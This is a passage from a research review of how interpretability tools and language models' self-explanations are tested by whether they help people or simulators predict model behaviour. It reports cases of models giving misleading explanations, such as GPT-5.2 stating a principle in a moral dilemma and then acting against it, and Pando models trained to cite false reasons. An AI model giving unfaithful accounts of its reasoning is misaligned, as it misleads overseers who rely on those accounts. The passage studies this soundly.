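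A unit might respond to one thing at its highest activity levels and to another at lower ones, which would make the harder test unfair. The researchers checked the activity distributions of 15 GoogLeNet units for signs of this. The distributions had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, with no separate group of extreme responses. This makes the objection less likely but doesn't rule it out, since a unit could respond to two things without producing two peaks.

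The units people predicted best in the easy task were not reliably the ones they predicted best in the harder tasks. Some of this is probably noise. With 30 answers per unit, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so some units looked easy only by chance. Averages over many units are much more reliable.

### Machines that take the two-choice test

Testing every unit with people is too expensive. The 2023 study cost about $12,000, and its researchers estimated that testing the roughly 7,000 units in GoogLeNet alone would take over 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. They released their data so that others could build an automatic substitute for human testing.

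Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, replaced the participants with a measure of how similar two images look. The measure, called LPIPS, compares the activity that two images produce in a separate image network. For each new photograph $x$, the program finds its similarity to the closest of the nine reference images $x_1, \dots, x_9$:

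$$s(x) = \max_{k=1,\dots,9} \text{sim}(x, x_k)$$

It then picks the photograph with the higher $s(x)$. Klindt and colleagues compared its choices with those of the people in the 2023 study, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement reached 0.71 for units in the early layers of one network and was weaker in later layers, where units tend to respond to objects rather than colours and textures.

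The program only compares pictures and has no description of the unit. It imitates people fairly well on early layers, which suggests that people may also be solving the task partly by visual matching. Like the human participants, the program did worse when the test images were less extreme.

*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024) extended the approach to more than 70 million units in 835 image models, after checking its measure against human answers and in a new experiment with people. It found that more accurate models tend to have units that are harder to predict. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) found a partly opposite pattern. One of its measures, how clear a common theme a unit's example images have, is lower for vision transformers but also for smaller and less accurate convolutional networks, the older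 type that includes GoogLeNet. The SemanticLens measures often did better than the human participants at the tasks used to validate them, so they are good tools for sorting images but can overstate how much people would understand.

The two rankings use different definitions of interpretability, and neither can establish which models people would find easier to understand. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) still uses human participants, but they describe a feature in their own words instead of choosing between two pictures. A program then scores how well each description matches the images that activate the feature most. Participants have to put into words what the images share, so it is harder to succeed by matching alone.

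### Scoring descriptions of neurons

Researchers who study language models can't show people pictures of what a unit responds to, so they use written descriptions. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated both the writing and the testing of these descriptions. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, in three steps:

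1. GPT-4 reads passages that strongly activate a neuron, together with the neuron's activity on each token (a word or part of a word), and writes a short description of what activates it.
2. GPT-4 then reads the description and other passages, without seeing the neuron's activity on them, and predicts that activity token by token.
3. A program compares the predictions with the real activity.

The score is the correlation between the two:

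$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})(a_t - \bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}}$$

Here $a_t$ is the neuron's real activity on token $t$, $s_t$ is the simulated activity, and the bars mark averages. The score is 1 if the simulated activity rises and falls exactly in proportion to the real activity, and about 0 if the two are unrelated. This is a forward simulation test in which GPT-4 simulates a single neuron instead of the whole target model.

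Bills and colleagues applied the method to all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. OpenAI acknowledged when it announced the work that the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly. Scores rose when GPT-4 came up with possible counterexamples and used them to revise its descriptions, and when a more capable model wrote the descriptions. GPT-4's descriptions were worse than those written by human contractors.

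That comparison shows who writes better descriptions, but it doesn't measure how well a person could predict the neuron from one, as the studies with images did. The low scores are also ambiguous. The description might be poor, GPT-4 might have simulated the neuron badly, or the neuron might have no short description, since many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

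A network may represent more concepts than it has neurons by using overlapping combinations of neurons. If so, individual neurons are the wrong thing to describe. Klindt and colleagues found some evidence for this in image networks, where the images that most strongly activated certain combinations of neurons looked more alike than the images that most strongly activated any single neuron.

Sparse autoencoders are now a common way to find such combinations, and researchers describe and test each learned feature as they would a neuron. One autoencoder can have millions of features, too many for people to inspect. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built an open system that writes and scores descriptions of these features. They added five scoring methods to the one used by Bills and colleagues. In one, a language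 model reads a description and several passages, and judges which passages activate the feature. This is easier than predicting the activity on every token, and it resembles the two-choice task with a written description in place of the reference images.

A high score on these tests shows that the description separates the passages that activate a feature from the others in the test. Researchers often also treat it as evidence that the feature represents a concept the model has learned, but two checks in 2025 gave reasons to doubt this.

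In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models whose parameters were random. The features they found got automated scores similar to those of features from trained models. This can happen because even a random network responds in a similar way each time it receives the same word, and an autoencoder can turn that regularity into a feature with an easy description, such as "the word 'watermelon'". The description is accurate, but the pattern comes from the text, not from anything the network learned. To credit a trained network with a concept, researchers therefore need to show that the same method doesn't find it in an untrained one.

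The other check looked for inputs that a feature misses. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, point out that the passages that activate a feature don't show when it fails to respond. Suppose a feature responds to only half of all mentions of watermelons. The passages that activate it all mention watermelons, while randomly chosen passages hardly ever do. A simulator given the description "watermelons" will separate the two groups almost perfectly, even though the feature doesn't respond to half of the mentions that the description says it should.

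Tian and colleagues define a feature's sensitivity as the share of similar passages that activate it. For each feature, they collected 15 short passages that activated it and had a language model write ten new ones like them. They then ran the new passages through the network and counted how many activated the feature. They did not give the language model a description of the feature, because a bad description could have lowered the measured sensitivity.

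The main test used an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Of the 2,061 testable features, 1,347 had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, but 82 of those responded to no more than half of the new passages, and 23 to no more than a fifth. Across all the features, sensitivity and interpretability were only weakly correlated (0.24).

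To check that the failures were real, human raters judged how similar the new passages were to a feature's original ones, without knowing which passages had failed. They rated 79% of the 62 failed passages indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of real passages that had activated the feature. One author helped with the ratings, but the raters also correctly judged passages written for other features to be unrelated or only weakly related.

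About 6% of the highly rated features missed at least half of the passages they should have responded to. The sample probably left out many of the worst cases, because the team started with 10,000 features and kept only those that occurred often enough and still responded to shortened passages. This mostly excluded rare features and features that depend on a long context.

Sensitivity was lower in larger autoencoders. It averaged between 0.92 and 0.94 for those with about 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million, and it fell with size in all seven types that the team tested. One known cause is that a specific feature can respond in place of a general one on some inputs. A feature for mathematics, for example, may stop responding to algebra once the autoencoder has a separate feature for it. The description "mathematics" then gives wrong predictions on the passages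 that a reader would think most obvious. Yet larger autoencoders generally get better automated interpretability scores, so a researcher who uses only those scores would miss the decline.

### From a unit's activity to the model's output

Even a perfect description of when a unit responds doesn't tell a person what the model will output. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, explain why by looking at how a sparse autoencoder works. If $x$ is a layer's activity, the autoencoder computes

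$$z_i = \sigma(x \cdot e_i + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = c + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

where $z_i$ is the activity of feature $i$, $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction of the layer's activity, $b_i$ and $c$ are learned constants, and the function $\sigma$ keeps most features at zero. The weights $e_i$ determine when the feature is active. The weights $d_i$ determine what it adds to the layer's activity, and therefore what later layers receive. A description written from activating passages covers only the first of these. Someone may know that a feature responds to harmful requests and still not know whether it makes the model refuse them.

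Liu and Deng measured what a feature does by setting its activity to zero and leaving everything else unchanged. They used the weights to find features that should push the model towards a coherent group of words, such as "trust", "trusted" and "distrust". They then zeroed each one on the passage that activated it most and recorded how the model's score for the feature's most closely associated word changed. For comparison, they did the same with another feature that was active at the same point and had a similar overall strength but no coherent group of words.

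In 16 sets of tests on two language models, removing the selected feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs. The median change in the word's score was between 0.8 and 7.1 for the selected features and between 0.02 and 0.13 for the others. If the scores of other words stay the same, a change of 0.8 roughly halves or doubles the odds that the model chooses the word, and a change of 0.13 alters them by about 14%. Two features can thus be equally active at the same time and have very different effects on the next word. A feature with little direct effect may still matter, for instance by changing which earlier words the model uses.

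These interventions connect the feature to the output, but the researchers took each measurement on the passage that activated the feature most. The effects may differ on passages that activate it less, since in the two-choice studies, what people had learned from the most extreme images helped them much less on slightly weaker ones. The interventions also involved no simulator, so they don't show whether knowing a feature's effect would help anyone predict the model.

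Predicting a model's output requires a person to combine the effects of many features, which participants in the hotel-review study struggled to do even for a linear classifier. A language model has far more features, and their effects don't simply add up. A test could link predictions about single features to predictions about output by telling people what activates a feature and what it does, then asking them to predict the model's output on ordinary inputs, with the feature in place and with it removed. A comparison group would make the same predictions after seeing the same outputs but no descriptions.

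## Language models that explain their own answers, 2023–2026

A chat model can write reasons for its own answers, so researchers don't need a separate explanation method such as LIME. They usually collect either a chain of thought, written before the answer, or a post-hoc explanation, written after it.

Researchers test these explanations by counterfactual simulation, in which a person reads a question, the model's answer and its reasons, then predicts the model's answer to a changed question. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, give the example of a user asking a model whether dolphins swim. The model answers yes and explains that all aquatic animals swim. A reader will then expect it to answer yes about starfish too. If it answers no, the explanation has misled the reader, even if "no" is the correct answer.

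### Precision and generality

Later work builds on a test that Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* They used yes/no questions and counted only those changed questions that are "simulatable", meaning that a person who has read the explanation can confidently guess the model's answer. They scored the explanations on precision and generality:

$$\text{precision} = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p}\bigl[\mathbf{1}[h_e(x') = M(x')]\bigr], \qquad \text{generality} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{x',\,x'' \sim p,\; x' \neq x''}\bigl[\alpha(x', x'')\bigr]$$

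Here $p$ is the distribution of simulatable questions, $M(x')$ is the model's answer to the question $x'$, $h_e(x')$ is the answer a person expects after reading the explanation $e$, and $\alpha$ measures how similar two questions are. Precision is the share of simulatable questions on which the person guesses correctly. Generality is high when those questions differ a lot from one another. An explanation needs both, as an anchor needs precision and coverage. An explanation that applies only to near-copies of the original question can be precise and still teach the reader little.

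Chen and colleagues found that explanations from models such as GPT-4 had low precision, and that precision was unrelated to how plausible people found the explanations. In Hase and Bansal's earlier study, students also could not tell which explanations helped them.

However, precision has no baseline, so a correct guess counts in the explanation's favor even if the person guessed correctly because the changed question has an obvious answer. A wrong guess can also have little to do with the explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* repeats an example from Chen and colleagues in which a model reasons that a hummingbird, at 2 grams, is heavier than a pea, at 1 gram. The changed question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, the simulator has to know what the model believes a dollar bill weighs, which the explanation doesn't cover.

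Limpijankit and colleagues extended the two scores to text generation. Nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary, so they checked whether the text contains what the explanation would lead a reader to expect. GPT-4 Turbo splits the explanation into small units of information, such as "the key event" for a news summary. A new article is simulatable if it has something to match every unit, and precision is the share of units that then appear in its summary. The other task was giving advice on medical questions from a Taiwanese health website. For that task, the patient's details in the explanation determine whether a new question is simulatable, and the suggested actions determine precision. Students checked the units by hand, with these results for GPT-4 Turbo's own explanations:

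| Task | Explanation | Generality | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Chain of thought | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| News summaries | Post-hoc | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Medical advice | Chain of thought | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Medical advice | Post-hoc | 0.26 | 0.59 |

The low precision on medical advice does not seem to be a scoring problem. GPT-4 Turbo split only 57% of the medical explanations correctly, compared with 96% of those for news, but precision rose to 1.00 when the researchers had the model write its advice with the explanation in view, so the scoring can identify advice that follows the explanation. The researchers suggest that medical advice is less predictable. For example, a person with chest pain during exercise might get a different suggestion after adding that they recently started a high-caffeine supplement.

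The high precision on news is harder to interpret because the study had no condition without explanations. The researchers prompted the model to describe its summaries in general terms, and almost any reader would expect a news summary to mention the key event, even without an explanation.

### The same test for people and machines

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, published in January 2026, added the missing baseline, a phase without explanations. Simulators first saw a question, the target model's answer and a changed version of the question. In a second phase, they also saw the model's explanation. The target models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3.3-70B. They answered yes/no questions that take some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop.

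The two researchers changed questions in seven ways to test how much the result depends on the kind of change. For three of these, language models wrote follow-up questions freely. The other four were particular kinds of edit. For the human test, they took 50 questions that GPT-4 had answered and changed each in all seven ways. The participants were 28 student volunteers, most of whom used language models frequently.

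| Changed question | Example of the change | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | free | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | free | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama-3.3 | free | 58% | 58% |
| Assumption reversed | "If there were no king of France but a president instead…" | 36% | 40% |
| Context added | "Given that this animal is a large wild tiger…" | 76% | 82% |
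| Word replaced | "car" becomes "sports car" | 76% | 80% |
| Quantity changed | "all birds" becomes "some birds" | 82% | 84% |
| All | | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Accuracy was 2 points higher overall with explanations, or 14 more correct answers out of 700. With that many answers, the 95% interval is up to about 5 points either way, so the gain could easily be due to chance. Participants also did the phase without explanations first, as in Hase and Bansal's experiment, so practice could account for some of the gain. Their average confidence rose much more with explanations, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

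Participants also wrote down how they made each prediction. They did well when the explanation contained a rule they could apply directly to the new question, but sometimes a convincing detail misled them. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that the model would judge police work dangerous. The researchers give this as a case where someone abandons a correct prediction because of a detail that had no bearing on the model's answer.

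Language models made much larger gains on the test. GPT-3.5-turbo, the weaker simulator, improved by about 30 percentage points on average, and GPT-4.1, the stronger one, by about 15. The researchers attribute the difference to GPT-4.1 predicting better without explanations, which left it less room to improve.

The language models had an easier test than the people, who had to answer every question. The models could decline, and the researchers counted a declined question as wrong. Averaged over all combinations of target model, explanation and changed question, explanations raised the share of questions attempted by about 32 percentage points for the weaker simulator and about 15 for the stronger one. Accuracy on the attempted questions rose by only two or three points, so most of the measured gain came from the simulators declining less often. This was still some improvement, because they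 answered more questions without becoming less accurate. If they had tossed a coin whenever they declined, the average gains would have been roughly half as large.

On the questions that people also answered, the language model and the human participants made the same prediction only about 60% of the time, with or without explanations. Random guessing would produce 50% agreement. The language model's results are therefore a poor guide to what the participants learned.

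### Attributions put into words

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (June 2026), by the same two researchers, compared a model's own reasons with attributions on a single scale. They used 1,204 pairs of questions, with both questions in a pair about the same Wikipedia passage. Some of the questions had no answer in the passage. The target models were three open language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

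An attribution method altered parts of the passage to find the sentence and the word that most affected the target model's answer. The researchers stated these in a fixed template, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", followed by the sentence. In another version, a language model rewrote the same evidence more fluently. The simulator, GPT-5-mini, then predicted the target model's answer to the second question. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of predictions that exactly matched the target model's answer.

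| Explanation of the first answer | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Most influential sentence and word | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Attribution rewritten by a language model | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Model's post-hoc explanation | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Model's chain of thought | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

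A randomly chosen sentence added only about 4.5 points for Llama, so the attribution did contain useful information. But the size of the gain depended on the simulator. With DeepSeek-R1 instead of GPT-5-mini, the most influential sentence added only 3.9 points for Llama, while the chain of thought still added 17.9.

These gains don't necessarily reflect knowledge of the target model. The simulator prompt printed in the paper contains the two questions, the first answer and the explanation, but not the passage, so an explanation that quotes the passage gives the simulator facts it lacked. In one case, the second question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, the simulator predicted a date. The chain of thought included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, and this information about the passage led the simulator to predict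 instead, correctly, that the model would find no answer. Access to such facts doesn't explain every result, since the rewritten attributions carried much the same facts and added only about two points.

To test how much the gains depended on the particular model, the researchers gave the simulator one model's chain of thought and had it predict another model's answers. A model's own reasoning added 21.5 points on average, and another model's added 19.6. The researchers conclude that most of the benefit comes from information about the task and a smaller part is specific to the model.

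They also trained a small student model to imitate each target model, with or without the target's explanations in the training data, much as Pruthi and colleagues had done. At test time the student saw the passage but no explanation. Training with sentence or word attributions changed its accuracy by between −1.0 and +0.2 points, while training with chains of thought added 15.3 points for Llama and 3.3 for Mistral. The student could not have copied from the explanations during the test, but part of the gain may have come from learning to read passages better.

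### Normalized simulatability gain

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) is the largest test of this kind. Its main measure adjusts the simulation gain for how much room the simulator had to improve:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

Normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is the increase in a simulator's accuracy from seeing the explanation, divided by the largest possible increase. If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain is 10 points out of a possible 30, so the NSG is one third. An NSG of 1 means the simulator predicts perfectly with the explanation. The measure becomes unstable when the simulator is nearly always right without the explanation. At a starting accuracy of 98%, one more correct answer in a hundred raises the NSG by 0.5.

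The researchers used seven datasets, covering heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, employee turnover, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. For most of them, they turned each record into a short description and asked the model for a yes/no prediction, such as whether a patient has heart disease. The changed question was another real record that differed from the first in at most two features. A patient might be older or have a different kind of chest pain. Earlier studies had often inserted random words or let a language model invent the changes, methods that can produce medically impossible patients.

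This gave 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each dataset. The researchers tested 18 target models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Five language models, four of them also targets, served as simulators. The accuracies below are averages over the five, and the last column is the share of cases in which all five were wrong after reading the explanation.

| Target model | Without explanation | With explanation | Gain (points) | NSG | All five wrong |
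|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 3.8 | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 10.3 | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 10.1 | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 9.6 | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 7.4 | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 7.8 | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 8.1 | 28.4% | 7.8% |

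Explanations helped for all 18 models. The gains ranged from 3.8 points to 10.8 points, with the largest for Gemma 3 4B, and the NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. Normalizing can change the order of the models. Gemini 3 Pro's explanations added more points than Gemini 3 Flash's, but Flash had the higher NSG because it was easier to predict without explanations. Larger models scored higher within the Qwen family, but size made no consistent difference among the proprietary models. More reasoning before the answer helped little.

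The NSG varied widely between datasets. Over all the models, it was 42.8% on diabetes but only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, where some models' explanations made predictions worse. Gemma 3 12B's NSG on the dilemmas was −30.4% (95% interval −44.9% to −17.4%). In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and gave the principle of "not taking active measures" as its reason. When the researchers exchanged the men and the women, it swerved, although someone who trusted the stated principle would have predicted that it would not.

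The researchers call an explanation highly misleading if all five simulators get the changed question wrong after reading it, which happened in roughly 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. The GPT-5.2 dilemma is a clear example. But the definition doesn't require any of the simulators to have been right beforehand, and on some of these questions the target model may have behaved so oddly that they would have failed anyway. The percentage is therefore better read as an upper limit on how often explanations are highly misleading.

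They also looked for patterns in these failures, including signs that models were concealing their use of sensitive characteristics. On the income questions, failures were more common when education changed, but not when race, sex or age did. On the breast cancer questions, failures were 1.83 times as common when the two records differed in whether the patient had received radiation therapy. The models seem to have had trouble describing how they used features relevant to the task, which is less worrying than hiding a bias.

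No explanation could remove all of the remaining error, because a model may answer the same question differently when asked again. The researchers estimated the effect of this inconsistency by asking two of the models each question many times. A simulator that always predicted the model's most likely answer would have an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual figures were 35.6% and 34.9%, so inconsistency explains only a minor part of the shortfall.

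### Another model's explanation

A simulator might improve because it learned something about the target model, or because any sensible discussion of the case would have helped. To tell these two effects apart, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. They used only the three best models in each family, and simulators from outside both families.

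| Family of the target model | NSG with its own explanation | NSG with another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The model's own explanation was better in every family, and all five differences are statistically significant. The researchers see this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage could instead come from models drawing on private reasoning they did before answering, but the Gemma models don't reason before answering and still had a 1.7-point advantage.

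The other models' explanations still supplied about nine tenths of the benefit, much the same share as in the test with Wikipedia passages. The model's own explanation had an advantage of about one point in ordinary accuracy. Another model that gives the same answer for ordinary reasons will often treat a similar patient the same way, so its explanation helps people predict the target model's answers even though it doesn't describe that model. The full gain is therefore a generous measure of faithfulness. The difference between the two columns is a stricter measure, and it is small but real.

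Part of the gain also came from correcting the simulators' tendency to predict changes that did not occur. When the target model gave the same answer to both questions, simulators without explanations wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases, depending on the simulator. With explanations, they did so in 12% to 20%. A simulator could avoid this error entirely by always predicting "no change", even with no information about the model. The two strongest simulators made the error least often and gained only about 5 points from explanations, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three.

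### Training a model to match its explanation

In all these studies, the target model stays fixed while researchers vary the explanation. *Self-CTRL* trains a model so that its explanations and its behaviour agree, which can improve a simulator's predictions in two ways. The training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\phi(y_{\text{meta}},\, y)\bigr]$$

where $y$ is the model's response to a request, $y_{\text{meta}}$ is its description of how it handles requests of that kind, and $\phi$ is high when the description predicts the response. The model produces the two in separate conversations, so it can't copy one from the other. Explanation training changes the descriptions to fit the responses. Behaviour training changes the responses to fit the descriptions.

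The researchers first tried explanation training on a task with an exact answer. They taught a model to produce sequences of heads and tails for 100 named coins, each with a different bias. The model also learned to state the bias for half of the coins. For the other half, it produced suitable sequences but could not state the bias. The researchers then used Self-CTRL on 40 coins from this second half, and the $R^2$ between the stated bias and the bias of the model's own sequences rose from −0.23 to 0.65. An $R^2$ of 1 would mean a perfect match, and a negative value means that stating the average bias every time would have been more accurate. On ten coins left out of this training, $R^2$ reached 0.64.

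They then applied the method to rules for handling sensitive requests. After explanation training, another model using the rules predicted refusals correctly 92% of the time, up from 36%. The original 36% is worse than random guessing on a yes/no prediction, so the model's first descriptions of itself were misleading. In the other direction, behaviour training cut the model's failure rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 15.0% to 0.5%.

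Behaviour training, which changes a model's behaviour to fit its stated rule, can raise a simulator's accuracy even when the wording of the rule stays the same. The rule becomes faithful, as intended, but the higher score doesn't show that the model has become better at describing itself.

Training can also make a model easier to predict without its explanation, which may raise or lower the gain. Suppose a simulator correctly predicts a chatbot's refusals 70% of the time without its rule and 80% with it. After training makes the chatbot more regular, these figures rise to 90% and 96%. The raw gain falls from 10 points to 6, but the NSG rises from 33% to 60%. If the chatbot becomes so regular that the simulator is right 98% of the time with or without the rule, both measures are zero, however accurate the rule is.

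The smallest Qwen model shows something similar without any special training. It almost always chose the same option across a whole dataset, so a simulator could predict much of its behavior from one answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that adding its explanations to its answers improved predictions less than for any other model tested. The paper also compared simulators that had seen both the answer and the explanation with simulators that had seen neither, and by that measure the same model had the largest gain in the Qwen family.

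### Why the gains look clearer than those of attribution methods

The gains from models' own reasons are not much larger than those in earlier studies. The students in Hase and Bansal's study improved by an average of 6.1 points on the counterfactual test, which is within the range of 3.8 to 10.8 points for the 18 language models. The newer studies measured the gains more precisely. The interval for LIME on the counterfactual test was about 10.6 points either way, while the interval for GPT-5.2's explanations runs from 8.9 to 10.3 points. Machine simulators can make tens of thousands of predictions, enough to establish statistically an effect that a small human study would miss.

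Using language models in place of people to make the predictions also limits what the gains mean. These models can often solve the task themselves, as the earlier tests of machine simulators showed, and the comparison with other models' explanations suggests that much of the new gain comes from solving the task rather than from learning about the particular model. The one study here that had people predict a model's answers both with and without its reasons found a gain of 2 points. So there is no good evidence yet that a model's own reasons help people more than LIME or a heat map does.

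One advantage of written reasons is that they can state a rule and when it applies. A heat map can show that age mattered to a diagnosis, but a sentence can add that the model rates patients over 50 as higher risk. Participants in the human study did best when the explanation contained a rule like this. But prose alone is not enough. A fluent rewriting of the attributions was less useful than a template that quoted a sentence from the passage, and the language models' written reasons gave no reliable gain in ALMANACS or in the 2026 replication of ConSim.

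Those two tests differ from the successful ones mainly in their questions. In both, the simulator read about some cases and then predicted others without seeing an explanation of a similar case. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, it had just read the model's reasons for a record that differed in at most two features. Hase and Bansal also found that explanations helped people predict a model's output on edited versions of an explained input, but not on unrelated inputs. The target models differ too. Those in ALMANACS were small and older, and small models tend to write less useful explanations. But how close the explained case is to the tested one probably matters at least as much as whether the explanation is in words or numbers.

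## Tools that read a model's internals, tested by prediction in 2026

A model's stated reasons can be missing or false. Mechanistic interpretability avoids relying on them by examining the network itself. Two studies in 2026 tested whether this helps predict what a model will do. Both used language-model agents as simulators and compared their predictions with and without a tool that reads the target model's internals.

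Suppose an investigator uses a tool that reads a model's internals and discovers that a chatbot refuses every request containing the word "bomb". If the chatbot would have stated this rule when asked, or if a few well-chosen requests would have exposed it, the discovery is no evidence that the tool was needed. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) use the term "elicitation confounder" for this problem, where what looks like evidence from inside the model may come from better questioning. Their benchmark, also called Pando, gives every simulator the same examples of the target model's behaviour and controls how truthfully the model explains itself.

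### Planted rules

Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned 720 versions of Gemma 2 2B, each to follow its own decision tree. Each version answers one kind of yes-or-no question: whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request to an AI system violates a policy. Every case has ten named fields, five binary and five numeric, and each tree uses one to four of them. A program drew the trees at random, so simulators can't do well by using their own judgment about which cars are worth buying.

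The versions also differ in the reasons they give. One third learned only to answer, one third learned to add the true reason, and the rest learned to add a false reason that mentions none of the fields in the true rule. In the online version of the paper, Zhong and colleagues give the example of a model that reports a policy violation because oversight is low, logging is off and the risk score is above 70. A truthful version gives those three reasons, while a misleading version gives the same answer but cites an unauthorised user, a complex request and a low trust score.

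The simulator receives ten random cases with the target model's answers and, in most conditions, one tool's output on those cases. GPT-5.1 writes a rule from this material, and GPT-4.1 applies the rule to 90 other cases. The tool never runs on those 90 cases, so its output can't leak their answers. One comparison condition provides only the ten examples. Another adds the target model's own explanation, which the researchers get by starting its reply with its answer and "because" and letting it continue.

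Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much internal access can improve predictions. For an ideal predictor that already knows the examples, the model's explanation and the new case, seeing a tool's output can raise accuracy by at most the square root of half the extra information, measured in nats, that the output carries about the model's answer. If the model truthfully states its whole rule, the extra information is zero and no tool can help this predictor. Otherwise a little information can be enough, since the limit allows a gain of ten percentage points from about 0.02 nats (0.03 bits) per answer. A real predictor can gain more than an ideal one, because a tool may draw its attention to something it could have worked out from the examples but didn't.

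### What the simulator gets from each tool

The main comparison includes six tools:

- The gradient measures how fast the model's preference for "yes" over "no" changes as each word of the input changes. A program adds up the scores for the words in each field.
- Relevance patching produces scores of the same kind, but changes how the calculation passes credit back through the network, using rules from layer-wise relevance propagation.
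- The logit lens converts the activity of each layer into the words the model would favour if it stopped there.
- Token matching lists the words whose representations at the network's input are most similar to the activity of each layer.
- The sparse autoencoder (SAE) tool lists the learned features with the most effect on the answer, each with a written description.
- Circuit tracing builds a graph that links the input words to the answer through learned features, with a weight on each link.

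Under one planted rule, the model recommends a car if and only if it is used. In one example, it answers yes for a used white 2016 BMW with 450 horsepower, priced at $37,259. Relevance patching gives the highest score to the car's condition (7.85), followed by its price (6.82) and year (4.80). The logit lens shows "yes" among the favoured words from the middle layers onwards, but the simulator already has that answer. The SAE tool's top features have descriptions such as "code structure and related programming concepts". This model was not trained to explain itself, and it writes nothing after "yes, because".

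The table shows how often the simulator's predictions matched the target model. Each figure is an average over 240 models, with a 90% interval of about two points either way.

| Information besides the ten examples | Models with no explanation | Truthful models | Misleading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
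| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Token matching | 74.6% | 73.5% | 75.1% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |

With truthful models, the simulator did best when it read the model's own explanation. The researchers cut these explanations to ten tokens, probably too few for a reason with three or four conditions, so longer ones might have helped more. When the explanation was false, it lowered accuracy slightly, and the simulator mentioned the decoy fields more often than chance.

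With the other two groups of models, relevance patching raised accuracy by 3.7 to 4.7 points and the plain gradient raised it by nearly 3. The remaining tools gave no reliable gain. The simulators all worked from the same models and examples, so the differences are probably more precise than the separate intervals suggest, but the plain gradient's advantage is still small compared with those intervals.

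A program with no access to the models' internals did almost as well as relevance patching. It generated 200,000 random decision trees, discarded those that didn't fit the ten examples, and predicted each new case by a vote among the rest. Its accuracy was 77.1% for models with no explanation and 78.5% for misleading ones. The program had an advantage because it was designed around the fact that the rules were decision trees. Even so, its scores suggest that GPT-5.1 did not use all the information in the examples, so some of the gain from relevance patching may have come from making up for that.

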